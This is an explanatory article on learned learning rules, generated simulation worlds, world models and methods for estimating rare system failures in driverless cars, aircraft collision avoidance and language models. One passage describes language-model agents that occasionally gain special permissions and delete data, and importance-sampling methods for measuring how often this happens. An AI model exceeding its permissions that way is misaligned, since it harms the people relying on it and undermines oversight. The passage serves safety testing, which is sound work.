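A learned rule is also harder to repair than an equation. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) uses the learned rule Disco103 to train agents whose partners are learning at the same time. Disco103 behaved differently from MAPPO, a conventional method for training groups of agents, and retuning did not remove the difference. The best settings raised Disco103's score by 0.001 on a flocking task and 0.016 on a navigation task, both within the margin of error.

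### An evolved head start

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) evolved starting weights instead of a learning rule. The networks had to link items with their attributes, for example that a canary can fly. Each network in a population of 100 trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The program then picked parents from the three that did best. Offspring inherited the weights their parent had before training, with a little random noise.

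In 4,000 generations of evolution, the networks did not get better at doing the task before training. But when the researchers trained them in the ordinary way, networks from the last generation reached more than 99% accuracy in 148 epochs, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 steps out of 1,000, no better than untrained ones. The researchers did not report a comparison of training speeds for this task.

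eLife published the study with its reviews, and the journal's editors called the work useful but the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer doubted that the method was new, citing work from 2018 and 2020 that had already combined evolved starting weights with learning. The other thought it artificial to evolve networks for a single problem, and asked for a comparison that would show how much selection contributed.

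That comparison matters because mutation alone might explain part of the speed-up. The starting weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, added 4,000 times, adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.63, so the weights could have grown several times larger without any selection. Networks of this kind often learn slowly when their starting weights are very small. Repeating the run with the same mutation but randomly chosen parents would show whether larger weights were the reason.

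Evolving the head start also took a lot of training. If the population stayed at 100, evolution used about 40 million epochs to save each later network 1,449 epochs, so it would take nearly 28,000 later networks to save as much training as evolution used. An engineer with only one task would train one network and copy it, so an evolved head start is practical only if it helps with many different tasks, which this study did not test.

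### Worlds that keep pace with the learner

A learning rule or policy can become general only if it is trained on many kinds of problems. Programs can generate simulated worlds much faster than people can build them, but most randomly generated worlds are too hard or too easy to show which agents are better.

In 2019, Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber introduced POET, which pairs each world with an agent. The worlds were two-dimensional obstacle courses and the agents were two-legged walkers. POET mutated the courses by making gaps wider, stumps taller or the ground rougher. It kept a new course only if the course was neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers, and gave priority to courses unlike those it already had. Each walker improved on its own course through an evolution strategy like the one Salimans and colleagues used. From time to time POET tried walkers on one another's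 courses, and replaced a course's walker if another did better there.

Training from scratch on the hardest of these courses failed, so walkers had to train on other courses first. In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into a crouching shuffle. A copy moved to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. Its descendant later returned to the flat course and replaced the crouching walker because it was faster. A person designing lessons for flat ground probably wouldn't have included stumps.

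DeepMind applied the idea to a much larger set of worlds. Its XLand system generates 3D landscapes, objects and goals, and in 2021 the company trained agents on about 3.4 million different XLand tasks. In 2023 it trained an agent called AdA in a version with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, favouring those at the edge of what the agent could do. Although AdA's weights were fixed after training, it could learn an unfamiliar task within a few attempts, about as fast as a person, because its network kept a memory of earlier attempts. It had learned to experiment and remember the results during training.

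Since then, some researchers have used language models to write the code for new worlds and judge which look interesting. GROOVE, which Gaspard describes, adapts grid worlds to a learning rule as the rule develops, concentrating on worlds where the rule falls furthest behind a reference algorithm. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had already found evidence that such simple worlds could be useful. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, they learned a rule partly in grid worlds, and the rule then worked on Atari games.

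Gaspard tried to replace human-designed games entirely with randomly generated worlds. Each world is a random neural network that takes 32 numbers and one of four actions and produces the next 32 numbers. Two more random networks determine the reward. An agent would learn nothing in most such worlds, so Gaspard kept only those where a version of DQN did better than repeating one action or a fixed cycle of actions. Gaspard then used sixteen of them to train a new learning rule with DiscoRL's procedure for 225 million steps.

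The rule improved on its random starting point in all 26 games Gaspard tried, including six designed by people. On four random worlds that passed the same screening but were not used in training, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. It scored below DQN on every human-designed game and was unreliable. In *Space Invaders*, three agents scored 271 to 284, close to DQN's average of 297, but the other two scored 19 and 34.

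Gaspard ran the discovery process only once and on a small budget, so a larger run might do much better. The random worlds may also be too alike. They all last 128 steps and give a reward at every step, while in a game like Acrobot the agent must swing back and forth for some time before its reward improves.

### Simulators learned from video

From recorded observations and actions, a world model learns the probability

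p(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)

of the next observation, given everything so far and the latest action. After training, the model can take its own prediction as the next input and continue from there. An agent can then practise inside these predictions without touching the real environment.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, learned the video game Minecraft this way from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The model first learned to predict compressed video frames, starting each one as random noise and cleaning it up in four passes. It then learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict when a task would earn a reward. Finally, the agent practised in imagined rollouts that began from recorded moments. Reinforcement learning pushed it towards actions with higher predicted rewards, while a penalty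 kept it from straying too far from the behaviour it had copied.

Dreamer 4 entered the real game only for the test, which was to find a diamond. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to do this. The agent succeeded in about seven of 1,000 hour-long attempts (0.7%). It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of attempts. An agent that was built on Google's Gemma 3 model and only imitated human players made one in 11%.

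An earlier version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had already found diamonds without any human data, but it practised in the real game for up to 100 million steps. That much trial and error is harmless in Minecraft, but a half-trained robot could do a lot of damage practising this way.

A world model can learn most of what it knows from video with no record of the actions. Hafner and colleagues gave a model the actions for only 100 hours of its gameplay video. By one measure of picture accuracy, it got 85% of the benefit of having all the actions, and by another, 100%. Ordinary video is far more plentiful than video with recorded actions, so this could make simulators of real places much easier to learn.

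The weakness is drift, which occurs because the model predicts each frame from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Suppose one frame in 10,000 contains an error from which the model can't recover. At 20 frames per second, 98% of ten-second rollouts would avoid such an error, but fewer than one in a thousand hour-long rollouts would. Dreamer 4 reduces the problem by starting from recorded play and by adding slight noise to earlier frames, so that it depends less on their details.

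Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4's world model by having a person attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14. In the best earlier model, the player completed only 5, because the model would fill in large structures after the player had placed just a few blocks. Dreamer 4 still bases its predictions on only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

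Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, covers a far wider range of scenes. It turns a written description into a world that a user can explore at 24 frames per second and that stays consistent for a few minutes. In January 2026 Google opened a public prototype, Project Genie, which limits each world to 60 seconds. Waymo has since built a driving simulator on the same model. Hafner and colleagues note that models like Genie 3 still struggle with the exact physics of objects and often need many processors to run one scene. Genie 3's controls were also too limited for their Minecraft tests because they included only camera movements and one interaction button.

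Generated worlds are most useful with an agent that can act in any of them. DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, uses the company's Gemini language model to follow instructions in 3D games. It sees only the screen and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. The first SIMA completed 31% of complex tasks, compared with 71% for people, and DeepMind says SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's performance. SIMA 2 could also follow instructions in new worlds generated by Genie 3. It practises tasks that Gemini sets and scores, and a later version trains on the recorded attempts. This removes most of the human labour, but if Gemini scores a failed attempt as a success, the next version learns to repeat the failure.

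Learned simulators can provide variety with little work, since a sentence can replace months of programming, but they don't guarantee that the rules are the same in every frame. A hand-written simulator may have the wrong friction, but its walls will still be there when the agent turns round, whereas a video model may lose a wall because it learned only to produce plausible pictures.

### 1.6 billion kilometres of driving

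Apple's driving study shows that a simple, hand-written world can produce a skilful driving policy. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), by Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, describes Gigaflow, a simulator that reduces traffic to maps and moving shapes. One policy controls every road user, with random differences in size and driving style. As the policy improves, so does the surrounding traffic, and the difficulty adjusts automatically.

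On one machine with eight graphics processors, Gigaflow simulates and learns from 42 years of driving, or about 7.2 million kilometres, every hour. That is about 46,000 times faster than real life for each processor. Dreamer 4's world model generates 21 frames per second on one processor for a game that runs at 20, so it barely keeps up with real time when it runs a single world. (Running many worlds together would narrow the gap.)

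The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training, which takes just over nine days at that speed. The team puts the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 in total. No company could collect that much driving experience on real roads in nine days.

Although it had never trained on human driving, the policy beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks built by other groups: CARLA, which has simulated towns, and nuPlan and Waymax, which replay or extend recordings of real traffic. In Gigaflow, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, or about 3 million kilometres.

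The benchmarks are better evidence than the 17.5-year figure, because in Gigaflow the policy meets only copies of itself, which may share its habits. The benchmarks include human behaviour that the policy didn't train on. But they are also simulations, and they give the policy the positions of other road users, so they don't test whether a car could recognise a cyclist through a wet camera lens.

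### Whether engineers need to evolve the learner

People wrote the learning algorithm in Apple's study. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, expects that engineers will also write the learning algorithm for artificial general intelligence (AGI) themselves, much as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds without breeding flying machines. AGI means AI that can learn and reason about any subject as people can.

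Byrnes's main argument is that automated search is poorly suited to inventing learning algorithms. Search works well for an image-recognition program, which runs in a fraction of a second and is too complicated for anyone to write. A learning algorithm, by contrast, rests on a few general principles and may have to run for weeks or months before anyone can tell how good it is. An outer loop that waits that long for each result gets so little information that it can adjust a few settings but can't invent an algorithm from scratch. Engineers would rather look at each result and fix the problem themselves.

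There is also a penalty in speed. If an automated search needs to sort a list, and the only operation it has is matrix multiplication, it may find a way to sort by multiplying matrices. Ordinary sorting code would be far faster. (One commenter thought the loss would usually be less than tenfold, since engineers can choose networks that suit their chips.)

Another commenter pointed to a search that had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method that learns from the difference between successive predictions. Byrnes replied that the search had chosen one formula, containing at most 104 bits of information, to fit into thousands of lines of code written by humans. The researchers had also made sure the options included known methods.

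DiscoRL is harder to answer in this way. In 2021 Byrnes could say that, as far as he knew, no attempt to learn a learning algorithm from scratch had produced leading results. DiscoRL's rule is a learned neural network, and it outperforms many human-designed rules. Its outer loop avoids the shortage of information because many agents learn at once, and the meta-gradient carries much more information about each life than a single score would. Still, people chose the environments and decided what the meta-network could read and produce, so the search could not find a kind of learning that doesn't fit that format.

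Further counterexamples are AdA and language models that pick up a new task from examples in a prompt, since training gave them a way to learn that nobody programmed. Byrnes accepts that GPT-3 does something like this, but doubts it is enough for AGI, because such a model can't keep building up knowledge indefinitely unless its weights change. One commenter who took learned learning algorithms more seriously guessed that a fully automated approach would need about 10³³ operations, up from an earlier guess of 10²⁸. Even 10³³ is a hundred-millionth of the 10⁴¹ in Cotra's evolution anchor.

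The other practical successes fit Byrnes's prediction well. Dreamer 4 and the Apple policy both use learning methods that people designed, and the artificial world provides only the experience. Sometimes a simulator lets the engineer remove the outer loop, which in nature is evolution slowly shaping what animals find pleasant or painful. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, instead wrote a reward that depends directly on the survival and spread of an agent's genes, including those its relatives carry. In two simple worlds, agents that learned from this reward survived and reproduced better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm.

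So far, engineers have had reason to automate parts of the learner but not to evolve the whole. It is still unclear which automatic method suits which part. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, point out that researchers had hardly compared the options. In one newer option, a language model rewrites learning rules as ordinary code, while an evolutionary program tests each version in simulated tasks and keeps the best. This is mutation and selection, but people can read the result, and the mutations draw on what human researchers already know. Byrnes's point about slow tests still applies, because selection can favour only strengths that show up in a test short enough to repeat many times.

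## Finding rare failures in simulation

A finished system may fail too rarely for ordinary test runs to show how often it fails. Testers can make dangerous events far more common in the simulation than in reality, then correct the results for the change. In a 2023 study of driverless cars, this cut the number of simulated tests needed by a factor of about 2,000. The correction works only for dangers that occur in the runs, so a tester who concentrates on one kind of failure can miss others and produce a precise estimate that is far too low.

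### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After *n* trials with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. After a thousand trips with no failures, the tester can say only that the system fails less than once in about 330 trips.

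Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show that driverless cars are at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or 275 million, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by then. (Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since covered about 275 million miles without human drivers, but most of that came after its cars were already carrying passengers.)

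This is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. To measure the death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much easier to study. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet matches that rate.

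In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point that the calculation also requires the car and the way people use it to stay the same throughout. Developers keep changing their software, and strictly speaking each change restarts the count.

### Why plain simulation struggles too

The obvious next step is to simulate realistic conditions, run millions of trips and count the failures. This is plain Monte Carlo simulation. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, give the typical size of its error, as a fraction of the true probability:

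√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)) ≈ 1/√(*np*)

If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, a tester can expect *np* failures in *n* runs. The precision of the estimated failure rate depends on how many failures the tester sees. A hundred failures give a relative error of about 10%, so if the system fails once in 10⁸ runs, reaching that precision takes about 10¹⁰ runs.

Whether that is feasible depends on the simulator. If each run lasts 500 steps, the aircraft simulator FALCON-S, at 73.6 million steps a second, would finish in about 19 hours, while the detailed household simulator that runs at 33 steps a second would need about 4,800 years. Testing a real car also means running the car's own software at every step, which can take much longer than simulating the traffic.

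### Three different goals

Testers can do better by searching for failures instead of waiting for them, but they first have to decide what they want to know. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate three goals. All three involve disturbances, things in the simulated world that the system under test doesn't control, such as wind or other drivers' moves. Each sequence of disturbances *x* has a probability *p*(*x*) of happening in reality, and the system either copes with it or fails.

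- Falsification looks for any *x* that makes the system fail. It gives engineers a bug to fix.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing *x* with the highest *p*(*x*). It helps them decide which bug to fix first.
- Failure probability estimation adds up *p*(*x*) over every *x* that leads to failure. A regulator deciding whether to approve the system needs this total.

People often confuse finding a failure with estimating how often a system fails. A single failure shows that the failure rate is above zero, but the rate could be one in a hundred or one in a trillion. Even the probability of the most likely failure is a poor guide to the total rate. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, and there are also 100,000 other possible failures, each with a probability of one in ten billion. The system then fails about once in 100,000 runs, which is 10,000 times the rate of the most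 likely failure alone.

A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety. Formal verification can sometimes prove that a system has no failures, but it has to consider every possibility, so it rarely works for a large neural network in a complicated world. Testers therefore usually treat the system as a black box, which means they feed it inputs and watch what it does.

Estimating the probability of failure is the hardest of the three goals, but doing so can also achieve the other two. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes a method that finds individual failures while building a map of where they lie. The tester can then use the map to identify the most likely failure.

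### Importance sampling

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting, the two main ways to estimate small probabilities, both date from the 1950s, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate.

Take again the driving system that crashes in one out of every thousand sudden cut-ins. If a cut-in happens on one trip in 10,000, the system has a cut-in crash on one trip in 10 million. Plain simulation would need 500 million trips to produce 50 of these crashes. Suppose the tester instead makes a cut-in happen on half of all simulated trips. In 100,000 trips there are now about 50,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Cut-ins are 5,000 times as common as they should be, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash, and the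 estimated rate per trip is

50 × (1/5,000) ÷ 100,000 = 10⁻⁷

This is the right answer, with an error of about 14%, from a five-thousandth of the runs.

In general, the tester draws each *x* from a new distribution *q* instead of the real one, *p*. If *F* is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that doesn't, the estimate is

P(failure) ≈ (1/*n*) × (*F*₁*w*₁ + *F*₂*w*₂ + … + *Fₙwₙ*), where *wᵢ* = *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

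An *x* that is ten times as common under *q* as in reality gets a weight of one tenth, which cancels the oversampling. The estimate is therefore unbiased (right on average over many repetitions), provided that *q* gives every possible failure some chance of appearing.

The ideal *q* would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in reality. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. But building this distribution requires already knowing the failure probability, so testers have to approximate the distribution.

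### How it gives a confident wrong answer

Suppose the car has a second weakness. On one trip in 100,000 there is debris on the road, never on the same trip as a cut-in, and the car hits it one time in ten. Debris crashes therefore happen on one trip in a million, ten times as often as cut-in crashes, and the true crash rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per trip.

The tester doesn't know about this and leaves debris at its natural frequency. Half of the 100,000 simulated trips have no cut-in, and those 50,000 trips contain an average of 0.05 debris crashes. About 95% of the time, the tester therefore sees no debris crash and reports a rate of 10⁻⁷, give or take 14%, when the true rate is eleven times as high.

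The other 5% of the time, a debris crash usually turns up once. It gets a weight of 2 because trips without a cut-in are sampled half as often as they should be. This raises the estimate to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 18 times too high. The method is still unbiased, so averaging thousands of repetitions would give the right answer, but a tester normally runs the study once.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. It is hard to detect because the usual warning sign is a wide spread in the weights, and the failures that would widen the spread are the ones *q* rarely samples. In a small example they constructed, most batches of samples missed these failures entirely, so the estimated spread was far too small and the estimate looked more reliable than it was.

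A tester can reduce this problem by analyzing trips with and without a cut-in separately. The 50,000 runs without a cut-in produced no crashes, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 6 × 10⁻⁵ on their crash rate. That bound is about 55 times the true total crash rate, but it reflects how little the study shows about these trips. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops error bounds that hold for a finite number of weighted runs and serve a similar purpose.

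Most research on importance sampling is about finding a better *q*. The cross-entropy method runs the simulation, keeps the most dangerous runs, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) points out that this method discards most of the runs and becomes unstable when there are very many variables or several separate kinds of failure. Another approach, used in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026), is to train a fast approximation of the simulator, use it to predict where failures lie, and run the full simulator there. Both approaches choose where to sample based on earlier runs or an approximate model, so neither can rule out a failure like the debris crashes.

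### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of steps that are each fairly common. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian once in 10⁸ runs, and the tester can define eight levels of increasing danger, such as smaller and smaller gaps between the two, ending in a collision. If a run that reaches one level has a 0.1 chance of reaching the next, the probability of a collision is

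0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁸

The tester starts with 1,000 ordinary runs. About 100 reach the first level, and the simulator saves the complete state of the world when each one does. The tester then starts 1,000 new runs from those saved states, with fresh random numbers, and about 100 of them reach the second level. After eight rounds, the tester multiplies the eight measured fractions.

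Each fraction has a relative error of √(0.9/(1,000 × 0.1)), or 9.5%. If the errors are independent, eight of them combine to √8 × 9.5%, or about 27%. The whole procedure takes 8,000 runs. Plain simulation would need about 1.4 billion runs to reach the same error, and 8,000 plain runs would have less than a 0.01% chance of producing even one collision.

Splitting resembles selection in simulated evolution, since the program copies the runs that get nearest to failure, varies them and discards the rest. The intermediate levels play the same role as the simpler logic functions in Avida, without which no population evolved the hardest one. Unlike simulated evolution, splitting counts the runs it discards, so the tester can estimate the probability of failure at the end.

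Bréhier and colleagues show that, for a given number of levels, the error is smallest when all the steps are equally likely. A tester rarely knows in advance where to put the levels, so the adaptive version sets them as it goes. It keeps a fixed number of runs, repeatedly removes the run that got the least far, and replaces it with a new one that gets further. By their formula, and under the same ideal conditions, the adaptive version would need about 5,000 runs to reach a 27% error.

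Those conditions rarely hold, and Bréhier and colleagues call them a severe limitation in practice. The 1,000 runs in each round start from only about 100 saved states, so many of them have the same early history. After eight rounds, most of the collisions may descend from a handful of the original runs. If those runs all involved pedestrians coming from the left, the estimate will largely miss collisions with pedestrians coming from the right. The real error is then larger than 27%, and the tester can measure it only by repeating the procedure several times.

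Splitting also needs a measure of danger that rises before the failure. A narrowing gap works for many collisions. It doesn't help if the car's camera fails without warning on an empty road, because there are no intermediate levels before that failure.

Researchers have also combined splitting with importance sampling, which makes it easier to cover several kinds of failure at once. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports that the combination gives accurate results for probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵. Plain simulation could easily estimate a probability of 10⁻², and even a failure with probability 10⁻⁵ is a thousand times as likely as the pedestrian collision.

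### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing pursues a different goal, the likeliest failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train an adversary by reinforcement learning. It controls the disturbances, and its reward has three parts:

- At every step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. Improbable disturbances therefore bring a large penalty.
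- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it loses points in proportion to how far the system was from failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary does best by causing a failure through the most probable sequence of events. Without the probability term, it would learn, for example, to make an oncoming car swerve across the road at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so engineers would learn very little from it.

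Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X was being developed to replace an older system, TCAS. The team received it as a compiled program and couldn't see its internal state, so their adversary worked only by choosing the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. Because the same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, the adversary could return to any promising moment and try different seeds from there.

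The adversary mainly controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. A failure was a near mid-air collision, with two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search tried 2,000 flight paths from each of 100 realistic two-aircraft encounters and found a near collision in 18 of the encounters. With three aircraft and 1,000 paths per encounter, it found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Plain Monte Carlo simulation, given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, found none.

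In one typical failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to react to a warning. By the time the pilot began to climb as instructed, the pilot's aircraft was below the other and climbing towards it. With three aircraft, the system sometimes instructed all of them to climb at the same rate, so they stayed at the same height as they converged. The developers already knew about this problem, which arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs, and were working on it.

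The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the adversary could cause a near collision, not a collision rate. The search failed in the other 82 encounters, and nobody knows whether a near collision was impossible in those or the adversary missed it. In a separate study of about six million simulated encounters without an adversary, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about one of every 5,700 encounters, compared with one in 4,600 for TCAS.

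The team also ran two simulators side by side to look for encounters that one system handled and the other didn't. Starting from 2,700 encounters, they found 10 in which ACAS X failed and the older system, TCAS, did not, and 22 of the reverse. This agrees with the large random studies that found ACAS X safer overall. ACAS X tended to warn later to avoid needless alarms, which sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast.

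The most likely failure in a simulator may not be the most likely in reality. Lee and colleagues note that their model left out the early alerts that tell pilots about nearby traffic, so real pilots are even less likely than the simulated ones to make a sudden move towards another aircraft. An adversary will exploit an omission like this if it makes a failure look more probable than it is.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that the method also tends to settle on one failure and leave the others unexplored. That makes it better for finding something to fix than for deciding whether a system is safe. It is still used to find failures, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships.

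### Training on the dangerous moments only

An adversary can also help to estimate how often a system fails, if the tester records how unusual the adversary's behaviour is. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) did this for driverless cars. Most of the simulated cars drive as people do in recorded data. At certain moments, a neural network raises the probability that one of the surrounding cars makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Importance sampling then corrects the crash rate for this raised probability.

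The main difficulty was training the network, because the few moments in traffic that have any bearing on a crash are lost among millions of uninformative ones. Feng and colleagues removed every moment when a crash was not a real possibility and joined up the rest. In a preliminary task, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress, while the version trained on the dangerous moments learned to cause crashes.

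The full method trained the network to make the final estimate as precise as possible, instead of rewarding it for crashes. On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one of every 6 million ordinary runs and about one of every 310 runs with the trained traffic. Each crash with the trained traffic therefore counted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash. After this correction, the crash rate matched the one from 234 million ordinary runs. The mix of crash types and the speeds at impact also matched, to within the precision of the test.

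The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m of two-lane highway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 25 km of three-lane highway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
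| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the last two rows, a real car drove round an empty track while its software received the positions of simulated cars, so it could have simulated crashes without hitting anything. The figures for ordinary traffic in those rows must be calculations, since nobody could drive a real car through 25 million tests. None of the figures include the computing needed to train the traffic. But the tester can reuse trained traffic on several systems, because the same traffic also worked on a second driving model without any changes, and testing was again about a thousand times faster.

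The comparison with 234 million ordinary runs makes the highway result convincing, because it would have exposed a common kind of crash that the trained traffic missed. The test-track results have no such check. Their estimate comes from 117 tests, so it can't include more than 117 crashes, and it wouldn't reflect a danger that the traffic never created.

Feng and colleagues ran into this problem. When they trained a version of the network on data from its own current behaviour, it caused more and more crashes, but the corrected estimate of the crash rate was too low. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate policy that did not change. They could detect the error only because they already knew the correct rate from ordinary simulation, which a tester using the method in practice would not know.

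The study covers only the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, not conditions such as bad weather. The corrected crash rate is only as accurate as the recorded driving data.

### Rare failures in language models

Yang and colleagues have extended importance sampling to language models, which choose each token at random according to a set of probabilities. Because of this randomness, a model that nearly always behaves well on a prompt may occasionally delete a database when given the same prompt. If people start a billion such runs a day, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once a day. Falsification, which here means searching for prompts that make the model misbehave, doesn't show how often it would misbehave on a given prompt.

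The method trains a copy of the model to produce the failure more often. A sample of ordinary outputs will probably contain no failures to learn from, so the training uses a related signal. If the failure is that an agent gains special permissions and then deletes data, for example, the signal could be the probability of a delete command. A penalty keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original. The tester then collects outputs from the copy and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

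These weights can easily become extreme because they multiply from token to token. If the copy makes each of 100 tokens 5% less likely than the original does, the output gets a weight of about 170.

The team tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, using two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Google's Gemma 2. For one group of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting the computation used to train the copy. A rival method, which changes outputs a little at a time and keeps those that score better, found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

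The estimates are still rough. For GPT-2 and events rarer than 10⁻⁷, each estimate used 128 outputs, and 95% of estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion failure from a one-in-a-million failure, but not to show whether a new version of a model is twice as safe as the last. If the training signal ignores one of the ways a failure can happen, the copy may never fail that way, and the penalty for drifting won't correct this.

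## Testing cars and nuclear weapons under conditions that cannot be staged

Engineers can't put a child in front of a moving car to see whether its software brakes in time, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. Both fields therefore depend on simulators. Driverless car companies check theirs against new evidence from the road every day, while weapons scientists check theirs against a fixed archive of old tests and against experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Even with daily evidence, simulation misses things. Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but in 2026 they repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes.

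### Replaying fatal crashes

Testers can replay a real fatal crash with the automated driver in place of a human, alter a recording of an ordinary drive, or generate a scene that nobody has recorded. The danger in a replay is certainly realistic because the crash really happened.

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started from all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a city where Waymo now runs taxis. An outside engineering firm worked out each vehicle's path and speed from police reports, photographs and data recorders, without knowing who wanted the reconstructions or why.

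Replacing the human driver with software complicates the test because the software may drive at a different speed. If the human was driving 20 mph over the limit and the software keeps to the limit, it will reach the junction after the other car has gone and avoid the crash only because it arrived late. The team therefore shifted the software's starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They started it far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle, and then let it drive normally.

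The simulator modelled the sensors' range, field of view and delays. The other driver never braked or swerved, which usually made the test harder than reality. The team ran each case five times and counted the worst result.

The study excluded some crashes because the records were missing, the road had changed, or the speed limit was above 45 mph. The software replaced only drivers of ordinary passenger vehicles, not motorcyclists or lorry drivers. That left 72 crashes, which produced 91 simulations because in some crashes the software could take either driver's place.

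| Driver the software replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected move started the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

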